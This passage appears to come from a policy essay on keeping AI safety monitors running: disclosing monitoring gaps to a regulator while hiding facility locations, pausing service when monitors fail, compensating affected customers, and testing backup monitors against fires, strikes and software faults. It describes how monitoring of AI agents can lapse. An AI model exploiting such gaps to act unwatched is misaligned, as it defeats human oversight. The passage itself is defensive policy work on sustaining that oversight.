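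Companies may fear that enemies will learn which buildings matter from reports to regulators. The nuclear industry has dealt with this for decades by sharing sensitive security information with the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission while restricting access to it. An AI regulator could similarly publish how long a monitoring gap lasted and keep its location secret.

Users have the most sympathetic objection to failing closed, because they lose service over a failure they didn't cause. A developer can reduce the harm by telling customers beforehand which functions will stop and by helping those without a substitute arrange one, but some will still lose work or money. If the pause protects strangers from a dangerous agent, it seems fair for the developer to compensate those customers. Compensation would also give the developer a reason to buy a better monitor.

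The rarity of fires and missile strikes isn't a good reason to skip most of the cheaper remedies, because filters and monitors also fail through software faults, bad updates and ordinary power cuts. An automatic weekly test of the backup monitor, for example, would be worth running even if nobody ever attacked a data center again. A developer could reasonably argue, however, that fires and missile strikes are too rare to justify the expense of keeping thousands of idle chips on another continent.
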